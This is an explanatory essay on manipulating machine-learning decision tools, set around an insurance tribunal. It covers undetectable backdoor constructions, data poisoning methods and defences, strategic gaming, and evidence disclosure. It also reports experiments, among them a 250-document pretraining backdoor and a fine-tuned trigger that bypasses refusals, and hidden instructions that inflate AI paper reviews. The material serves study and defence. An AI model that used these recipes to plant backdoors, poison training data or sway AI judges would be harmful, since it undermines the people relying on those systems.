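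A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the definition holds for a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for a tester who has every weight of the model.

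The black-box construction works for any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of each application is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the component overrides the model's decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so the bank cannot find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing some altered applications does not help anyone make another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But the construction does not hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model itself.

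The white-box construction works on a type of small network that multiplies the input by random vectors, takes the cosine of each result and adds up the cosines with learned weights. The sign of the total is the decision. A dishonest company draws the vectors from a doctored distribution, chosen so that adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the total, which flips the decision. To tell the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar construction for another type of small network depends on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy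 data.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary numerical software, but at sizes for which nobody has shown that the lattice problem is hard.

The bank has few good remedies. More training may not help, because any network can be converted into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach is much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the company's expertise.

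The white-box result has limits. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large language models do not meet these conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can read how it works. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled components. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks but acknowledges that it does not prove full white-box undetectability.

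Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the cosine construction has a further weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the company's own. Their own backdoor avoids this weakness and stays hidden even from testers with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks shrinks as the compression increases, so by the bound above every test comes close to guessing. The trainer gains the ability to change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which is narrower than control over decisions. Clean networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but under standard cryptographic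 assumptions nobody can find them without the trainer's secret.

### What this means for ordinary poisoning

An insurer that files slanted surveys does not choose the tool's random numbers or write its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in a trained model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the training labels.

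If a model can learn the attacker's rule by training on labelled examples, a defender who has as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot teach it to the model through training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, or chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training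 examples.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a tribunal that suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko tried to get round this by using an existing method to extract likely triggers from the backdoored model. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. For one or two strings, the extracted examples worked as well as true ones. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The theorem also addresses how to identify a trigger, not how to test whether a model has a backdoor.

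A tribunal buying a tool therefore faces different risks from the tool's trainer and from litigants. A dishonest trainer may be able to use cryptography to hide tampering so well that inspecting the finished model is futile in principle. Litigants who can only contribute records cannot hide tampering this way, but the tribunal still has to work out what to look for.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

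Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. It builds on a technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face, where totals wrap round, and gives wrong answers for a scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three sums has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time, even if the program always fails when given x and y directly. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare.

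The same idea works for a model that predicts amounts, if the true amounts are close to a linear function of the inputs. To check the householder's claim, the defender generates two random claims that lie on a straight line with hers, asks the model for both amounts and extends the line to her claim. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect on the result. The number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs. In the basic version, however, the error can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, so a guarantee to within £4,000 on a claim with 20 inputs requires a model accurate to within £10 on most random claims. A refined version does better if the noise in the true amounts is benign.

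If its assumption about the world holds, the method is secure however maliciously the model was trained. The assumption of linearity might be tolerable for repair costs, but it is untenable for whether the slates were already failing before the gale, and nobody knows how to generate a random case file that lies on a line with a real one.

A more familiar remedy is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This weakens triggers that are smaller than the alterations, but it fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers for every input near the target.

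### Guarantees from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned records without trying to identify them. The method splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A record's assignment to a part should depend only on its contents, for example through a hash. If it depended on the record's position in the file, one inserted record could shift all the later ones into different parts.

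Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 for the householder. An inserted record enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 insertions she still wins by at least 51 to 50, so reversing the decision would take at least 20. This holds even if the insurer knows the method and chooses the most damaging records possible. Altering an existing record amounts to deleting one and inserting another, which may change two votes, so the guarantee covers only nine alterations.

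*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned records. The guarantee does not mean that the original vote was correct. It also covers only a fixed number of poisoned records, and an insurer that supplies 5% of an archive of 10,000 records controls 500 of them.

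Splitting the data leaves each model with only a small part to learn from. An archive of 1,500 awards split 101 ways gives each model about 15. Where error falls with the square root of the number of examples, each model's sampling error is about ten times that of one model trained on the whole archive. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the builder also has to run 101 models for every decision. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test decisions against more than 500 inserted images for recognising handwritten digits, but against only nine for recognising objects in small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by splitting the data more finely and using each record in several models.

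The method loses the most accuracy on rare cases because it limits the influence of every small group of records, true or false. If the archive holds 20 honest awards about frost, at least 81 of the 101 models were trained without any of them. Ten false awards can change at most ten votes, but the 20 honest awards can change at most 20, too few to overturn a large majority that misapplies the general pattern to frost.

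The cap no longer holds if the builder makes all 101 models by fine-tuning the same general-purpose language model, because a single poisoned document in that model's original training data could affect every vote.

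## Theory of what an interested party gains by misleading the system

An attack that is feasible and hard to detect may still not be worth attempting. Whether a litigant would attempt it depends on her advantage, which is the difference between the average decision on the manipulated file and the average decision on the file she would have submitted honestly, with the facts, the opponent's file and the tool held fixed. If the householder could expect £9,000 on an honest file and £12,000 with the roofer's inflated invoice in it, her advantage is £3,000. The insurer's advantage is the amount by which its manipulation lowers the expected award.

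The verdict change rate can overstate what a manipulator gains, because it also counts changes that hurt the manipulator. Suppose a hidden instruction changes the verdict in 12% of cases, 9% in the insurer's favour and 3% against it. The insurer's net advantage is six percentage points. If £14,000 is at stake in each case, the insurer gains an average of £840 a case, before subtracting the cost of the attempt and the risk of punishment.

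A party can gain an advantage without being dishonest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" for methods that break no rule but give someone an unintended benefit. Its example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

### Choosing a rule when people respond to it

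Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his data, at a cost that both players know. He does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Jury scores a point if the decision is right for the original data.

Suppose the tribunal owes a fixed grant of £4,000 to every householder who lost more than 20 square metres of slate, and that each square metre of exaggeration costs £500 to arrange. A householder can then profitably exaggerate by any amount less than eight square metres. If the tribunal pays everyone whose survey shows more than 20, people who lost as little as 13 will collect. If it instead requires at least 28, only those who lost more than 20 can reach that figure at a profit, and all of them can, so every decision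 is correct.

The rule is accurate only because everyone games it. If two neighbours each lose 24 square metres, the one who files a truthful survey gets nothing, while the one who spends £2,000 exaggerating the damage collects £4,000. When a tool's builder reports that it is "robust to gaming" in this sense, the builder may have moved the cost of gaming onto honest claimants.

Finding the best rule is easy in this example because the cost depends only on the number of square metres. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broader class of "separable" costs, where each state of the data is assigned a number and the cost of moving between two states is the difference. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative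 Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. These results concern the worst case, and a builder with three or four gameable inputs may still find a good rule by trial and error.

Hardt and colleagues reject keeping the rule secret as a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. In the tribunal, secrecy would also give an insurer with hundreds of decisions in its files an unfair advantage over a householder with one claim, because only the insurer could work out what the tool rewards.

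### How much weight a gameable file deserves

A tribunal that decides how much money to award can respond to gaming by giving the case file less weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) calculate how far to reduce that weight.

In a simplified version of their model, t is the true merit of a claim and g is the party's gaming ability, meaning how far the party can exaggerate at a given cost. Both are distances from the average, they are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The tool gives the file a weight b. Parties exaggerate in proportion to b, because exaggeration pays better when the tool relies on the file more heavily. After the tool has subtracted the average amount of exaggeration, the file shows

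x = t + b × g

and the tool decides b × x. Its error is b × x − t, or (b − 1) × t + b² × g, so the expected squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the cost of discounting true merit, and the second is the damage from gaming.

| Weight b | Error from discounting merit | Error from gaming | Total error | Gain from one extra unit of gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the file) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
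| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.68 (refit repeatedly) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 1 (full trust) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A builder who trains the tool on files from before anyone had a reason to game it will choose full trust, a weight of 1. Once parties respond, the tool does no better than if it ignored their files. If the builder refits the tool to the new files, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + b²), where b is the weight under which those files were produced. The first refit therefore gives 0.5. Parties then exaggerate less, so the next refit gives 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The process settles at about 0.68, where the tool is the best possible fit to the files it receives.

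A weight of 0.59 is still better than 0.68. The fit is best at 0.68, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens it, but doing so reduces exaggeration and makes every file more informative. At 0.68, the whole error of 0.32 comes from what cannot be learned from the files. At 0.59, that part falls to about 0.26 and underusing the files adds 0.03, for a total of about 0.29.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to keep to. Once parties have submitted their files under that weight, the tribunal would decide those cases more accurately with a weight of 0.74. If it switches, parties will expect it to do so again, and the weight drifts back to 0.68. Routine retraining on recent cases makes this switch automatically. A tribunal could publish a fixed weight and keep to it, but Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank in a competitive market would put itself at a disadvantage by using credit data less fully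 than its rivals.

Even with the best weight, parties who are better at gaming the system have an advantage. The decision is b × t + b² × g, where b is the weight, t is merit and g is gaming ability, so two parties with equal merit get different decisions if their gaming abilities differ. The tool can subtract the average exaggeration, but it cannot identify who exaggerated more than average. At a weight of 0.59, one extra unit of gaming ability raises the decision as much as 0.59 extra units of merit.

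An honest party does worse than the average gamer. If the average party has one unit more gaming ability than a party that never exaggerates, the tool's correction for exaggeration lowers the honest party's decision by 0.35. The average party raises its decision by 0.35 by exaggerating and loses the same amount to the correction, so it gains nothing. In one version of the model, exaggerating also leaves it 0.17 worse off, but it would lose more by stopping.

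Frankel and Kartik consider one party per decision. If an opponent exaggerates in the other direction, the two exaggerations cancel on average, but their variances add if the parties' gaming abilities are independent. The error becomes (1 − b)² + 2b⁴, so the best weight b falls to 0.5 and the smallest possible error rises to 0.375. Adding an opponent therefore makes the tribunal fairer on average but less accurate in individual cases. The exaggerations cancel completely only if the two parties are equally good at gaming in every dispute.

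The analysis also assumes that merit and gaming ability are independent. If people with good claims tend to be good at presenting them, exaggeration does less harm to the tool's accuracy. Frankel and Kartik suggest the opposite pattern for online shops, where sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

### Checks and penalties

The tribunal can also check the evidence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the game between Jury and Contestant. They calculate the "rent" on each kind of evidence, which is how much better a party does by faking it than by taking the best honest option, before any risk of detection. Faking stops paying when

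chance of detection × loss on detection ≥ rent

Suppose someone who would otherwise get nothing can win £14,000 with a forged photograph that costs £1,000 to make. Her rent, the net gain if the forgery goes undetected, is £13,000. If she is caught, she loses the award and pays a £6,000 fine, a total of £20,000, so the tribunal must detect at least 65% of forgeries to deter her. If the fine is £116,000, the total is £130,000 and detecting 10% is enough.

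Forgers respond only to the product of the chance of being caught and the penalty, so a heavy penalty with little checking deters them as well as a lighter penalty with more checking if the product is the same. The two policies affect honest people differently, because checks sometimes flag a genuine document and a heavy penalty then falls on someone innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the reverse. They also find that welfare peaks at the level of checking that just makes faking unprofitable, since any further checking adds false accusations without deterring anyone else.

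The more a tool relies on photographs, the more a party gains by forging one and the more checking the tribunal needs to do. If the tribunal can do this checking, it can go on using evidence that it would otherwise have to give less weight. The calculation assumes that parties know the chance of detection and respond to it rationally. It also treats each case separately, which may overstate the temptation for an insurer, since a tribunal that catches it once can check its other files more closely.

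### When silence gives a party away

An interested party can also mislead by withholding facts rather than falsifying them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) introduced "persuasion games" to study this, and suggested courtroom battles as an application. In its main example, a salesman can reveal or conceal each fact about a product but cannot misreport it. If concealment is detectable and disclosure costs nothing, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

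Suppose the insurer's surveyor rated the roof's condition before the gale from 1 (sound) to 5 (failing), with every rating equally likely, and that a higher rating helps the insurer. If the insurer files no survey, the tribunal might assume the average, 3. An insurer with a 4 or a 5 will then disclose it. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an insurer with a 3 discloses as well. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so an insurer with a 2 also discloses, and only an insurer with a 1 (a sound roof) files nothing.

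The argument fails if the tribunal does not know whether a survey exists. Suppose only half of insurers commission one. The silent group then includes insurers with nothing to disclose, so the reasoning stops early. Insurers with a rating of 3, 4 or 5 disclose it, those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the roofs in the silent group average about 2.6. An insurer that hides a rating of 1 gains about 1.6 points. Because others hide low ratings, an insurer that never had a survey is treated as though its roof were a 2.6, when the fair estimate is 3.

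A decision-maker who draws no conclusion from missing evidence does worse. If the tool keeps its estimate of 3 whenever there is no survey, an insurer can hide any rating below 3 and gain up to two points. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) cites experiments in which people were less sceptical about missing evidence than the theory requires. A tool trained on past awards has little chance of learning the right amount of scepticism, because the archive lacks the surveys that insurers withheld.

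### What rival parties bring out

In a dispute, one party often gains by disclosing what the other withholds. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between parties brings out the truth. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what evidence a party might hold can rely on scepticism and may not need competition at all. Competition is most useful to a naive decision-maker, provided that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In an insurance dispute, for example, the insurer wants to correct a tool that is about to award too much, and the householder wants to correct one that is about to award too little.

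This works only if the party that wants to make the correction has the evidence for it. The householder would file the five photographs that the insurer withheld, but she does not have them and may not know they exist.

Cao and Sun study the case in which each side controls its own evidence and the decision-maker averages whatever it sees. To adapt their example to the tribunal, suppose each side holds many surveys, of which one in five gives a repair cost of £9,000 and the rest give £4,000, so the true average is £5,000. If the householder files only high surveys, the insurer files only low ones and the tool gives each side equal weight, the award is £6,500. That is £1,500 too high, even though every survey is genuine and the parties oppose each other.

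The remedy they analyse is to assign each survey a weight before anyone knows its result, and to cancel that weight if the owner withholds the survey. The householder and the insurer have the same number of places, but she can fill only a fifth of hers with surveys of £9,000, while the insurer can fill four-fifths of its places with surveys of £4,000. The visible record then has the same mixture as the full set of surveys, and the average returns to £5,000.

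This result holds for large collections of evidence drawn from the same source. If the two sides' surveys come from different sources, equal weights may be wrong. Even when equal weights remove the bias, the decision is less precise than it would be with full disclosure. A tribunal would also need to know about every survey before its owner saw the result, and most disputes begin after at least one side has seen its results.

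A similar problem arises when one side can afford more evidence than the other. Suppose that survey estimates for a roof follow a bell curve centred on the true cost, with a standard deviation of £2,000. An insurer that commissions five surveys and files the lowest will, on average, file one about £2,300 below the true cost. If the householder can afford only one survey and the tool averages the two, the award will be about £1,160 too low on average. If she could also commission five and file the highest, the two errors would cancel on average, so competition corrects this kind of bias only when both sides can afford to compete.

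### When parties can forge

The disclosure results assume that parties cannot lie. If forging a favourable survey cost nothing, every insurer would file one, and the surveys would be uninformative. Evidence remains informative when it costs more to produce for a false claim than for a true one. Frankel and Kartik note that, under conditions the economist Michael Spence described in 1973, this difference in cost can reveal the truth completely.

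How much a piece of evidence proves depends on the amount at stake. Suppose a genuine photograph costs £5 to retrieve and a convincing forgery costs £1,000. Forging one to win £800 would lose money, so a photograph is strong evidence in a claim of that size. In a claim for £18,000, the same photograph proves much less because a forgery would be profitable. A tool trained on an archive of mostly small claims will therefore give photographs too much weight in large ones. The difference in cost between genuine and forged photographs also shrinks as forgery gets cheaper. If a forgery cost £20, a photograph would be weak evidence in almost any claim.

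Skreta and Perez-Richet, in *Test Design under Falsification*, study how to design a test when someone can pay to falsify what goes into it. Under the fixed grant, a householder just below the threshold gains £4,000 from the last square metre of exaggeration. If the tribunal instead paid £200 for each square metre, up to £4,000, exaggerating by one more would bring in £200 and cost £500, so nobody would exaggerate and the tribunal would not have to detect exaggeration. But it would also pay £2,000 to a householder who lost ten square metres, whom the original rule was meant to exclude. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, a decision that responds less sharply to the evidence attracts less manipulation but follows the intended rule less closely.

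A party can sometimes mislead a system by withholding evidence just often enough to match the parties it is imitating. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, give an example from litigation. A claimant's loss is medium or high, and a certain document proves only that it is not low. Claimants have the document in 60% of medium cases and 40% of high ones. A claimant with a medium loss says that it is high and, when she has the document, withholds it a third of the time. She then produces it in 40% of cases (60% × 2/3), exactly as often as claimants with high losses. Banerjee and Chen call this a "perfect deception". They prove that when one is possible, no procedure can reliably give the two groups different awards without depending on what the parties want. A company with hundreds of claims could carry out the deception by withholding a third of its documents,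 while a householder with one claim would have to decide at random whether to withhold hers.

The deception fails if a high loss sometimes, even rarely, produces a document that a medium loss never does. The impostor cannot produce that document, so her evidence cannot match the pattern from a high loss. The parties could then, in theory, expose her by betting on how often each kind of document turns up. Banerjee and Chen do not offer their procedure as practical, and their basic version assumes that both litigants know the true loss.

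### Secret channels and rehearsal

An opponent can correct only what she can see. A householder can use her own photographs to answer an insurer's claim that her slates were rotten, but she cannot answer an instruction hidden in the insurer's survey, because she does not know it is there. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports controlled studies in which such instructions raised the ratings that AI reviewers gave to scientific papers. Slanted surveys in the training archive also go unanswered, because the householder has no occasion to challenge files from other people's disputes.

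Rehearsal gives a party an advantage even when everything in its file is visible and true. An insurer with access to the same model, or to a similar commercial one, can test many drafts of its argument and file the one that produces the lowest award. Suppose that rewording the argument, with the facts unchanged, shifts the tool's award at random along a bell curve with a standard deviation of £500. The average gain from filing the best draft is then about £770 with ten drafts, £1,250 with a hundred and £1,620 with a thousand. The early drafts add the most, so a party does not need a large budget to benefit.

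*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes experiments in which researchers kept a scientific paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly revised its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. It also reports a study in which rewriting papers without changing their content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Authors may not need access to the model, since *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording could sway AI reviewers even when the author did not know their model or instructions.

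If both parties rehearse equally well, their gains roughly cancel. Letting householders use the tool before they file would therefore reduce the insurer's advantage, but it would also teach more people how to game the tool. Rehearsal helps only if the tool reacts to the wording in the same way at the hearing. A tribunal could make rehearsal less effective by having the tool decide from several neutral summaries of each argument, if the summaries removed the wording that made the difference.

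### When imperfect detection might help

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) describes a case in which moderate detection of hidden instructions works better than detecting as many as possible. A tribunal would normally want to detect all it can, because opponents cannot see these instructions. In the paper's model of scientific peer review, authors can hide instructions in their papers, and referees either read a paper or pass it to an AI. If AI reviews are cheap, referees may delegate everything. If the AI is also poor at judging quality, its reviews carry too little information, and the market for papers collapses.

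Whether an author gains from manipulating an AI reviewer can depend on the quality of the paper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI accepts 80% of good papers and 30% of weak ones without manipulation, and that an instruction hidden in a paper guarantees acceptance if undetected and rejection if detected. An author with a good paper gains from hiding an instruction only if the chance of detection is below 20%, while an author with a weak paper gains if it is below 70%. If the chance is between 20% and 70%, only authors with weak papers have an incentive to hide instructions.

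In Gans's model, when detection is neither very weak nor very strong, only authors with weak papers insert instructions to manipulate the AI's review. A detected instruction therefore shows that the paper is weak, which the AI's review could not reliably establish. Referees then read some papers themselves and leave others to the AI, which can keep the market going. If detection were very weak, authors with good papers would manipulate too, and a detected instruction would not indicate the paper's quality. If it were very strong, nobody would manipulate, so there would be nothing to detect and referees would go back to delegating every review to the AI.

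The benefit disappears once the AI is of intermediate or high quality. Strong detection is then best, because the AI can review papers efficiently on its own. Even when the AI is poor, the argument does not apply well to a tribunal. Gans's result concerns total welfare, but a householder who loses because of an undetected instruction does not benefit when adjudicators pay closer attention to other people's files. A tribunal that wants its adjudicators to stay alert could plant its own test documents without involving the parties.

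The model also depends on how human reviewers respond to AI assistance, which theory cannot settle. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests that journals choose at random which reviewers receive an AI assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree depending on how many of them saw it. The journals would not need to know the papers' true quality. A tribunal with two adjudicators on each case could run the same experiment, although closer agreement might mean only that both had copied the tool's assessment.

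## Experiments that corrupt training data

The number of false records needed to change a trained model depends on how the model learns, so researchers have to measure it by experiment. Most train the same kind of model twice, once on clean data and once on data they have altered, and compare the results.

### From spam filters to drug doses

The first targets were small programs that retrained often. A spam filter studied in 2008 learned from whatever mail arrived, so anyone could poison it by sending email. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples with as wide a gap as possible. They took a mislabelled example, calculated how a small change to it would affect the retrained model's errors on other data, and altered it step by step in the direction that raised those errors fastest.

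BadNets changed the aim from making a model worse to controlling it, with a 2017 demonstration in which a patch on an image determined its class. A year later, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues studied attacks on regression models, which predict amounts. One of their datasets recorded the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, each patient needed, and they showed that a minority of poisoned records could substantially change the predicted doses. They also proposed a defence that repeatedly fits the model to the records it predicts best and sets the others aside, though this may exclude genuine records of unusual patients.

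### How the main methods work

In label flipping, the attacker changes the recorded outcome but not the evidence. Someone with access to the tribunal's archive could change "£18,000 awarded" to "dismissed" in some of the files about slate roofs. The tool then learns a rule that is less favourable to householders with similar roofs.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger that honest files almost never contain, such as an odd style of reference number. He adds it to a set of files and labels them all with the outcome he wants. The trigger now predicts that outcome almost perfectly within the archive, while the other evidence in those files supports different outcomes, so the model learns to give the trigger a heavy weight. That weight doesn't affect files without the trigger, so the model's accuracy on them barely changes. Later the attacker puts the trigger in a case he wants to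 win.

Attackers who cannot change outcomes can use clean-label poisoning. An insurer could put the odd reference number only in surveys for cases it is certain to win on the merits. The tribunal decides those cases correctly and every label is true, but in the archive the reference number is still associated with wins for the insurer. The model learns this association only weakly because the genuine evidence already explains the outcomes, so clean-label backdoors usually take more poisoned examples. Some researchers strengthen them by degrading the genuine evidence in those examples, which leaves the trigger as the easiest thing to learn from.

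### Ordinary classifiers

Many decision systems still use simple models that turn a row of numbers into a score or a category. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with backdoors on three such models. They trained each on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested it on 2,000 more. For label flipping, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they took the same shares of images, stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square in one corner of each, and gave them all the same label. The table gives their results at 20%.

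| Images | Model | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor planted | Triggered images put in the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
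| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

The random forest had the best accuracy and lost almost none of it to flipped labels, but the backdoor trigger worked on it every time. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, here 100, each trained on a different random sample of the images. Random wrong labels cause different errors in different trees, and the vote evens them out. The backdoor causes the same error in every tree, because each tree's sample contains many images with the white square, so the vote does not remove it.

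The experiment's design favored the attacker. The corner of a digit image is almost always black, so a white square there is about as conspicuous a signal as a model could get. The smallest dose Khan and Abusaqer tested was 5%, or 400 images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller one would work. They used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. With 2,000 test images, accuracies near 94% can easily vary by half a percentage point by chance, so the small differences between the random forest's scores mean little.

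### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned the pretraining (initial training) of language models usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

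The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each set. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

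The researchers designed a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions shows up only after someone has trained the model to refuse them.

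The researchers measured success by having each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

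The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the trigger had raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The size of the effect did vary. In charts published by Anthropic, the rise in perplexity with 250 documents ended at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The effect was therefore weakest in the model with the highest share of poisoned text, the opposite of what would happen if clean text diluted the poison.

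The researchers then trained a model to switch from English to German, to check that the result did not depend on gibberish. To save money, they resumed pretraining from a saved copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that a program processes before adjusting the parameters once. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test, where batches consisted entirely of poison, the attack needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to reach a high success rate. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack with thinly spread poison, and other attacks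 may need many more documents or fewer.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. For each poisoned example, they included a harmful question without the trigger, answered by a refusal, so the model would learn to tell the two apart. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they raised the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The result also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. Both models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong.

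### Count and percentage

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training text, attacking the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Training on ten times as much text would raise that to 1.5 million documents, even if the developer spent nothing on security. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger training set gives no such protection. It may even help the attacker, because collecting text from more websites creates more places to publish poisoned documents.

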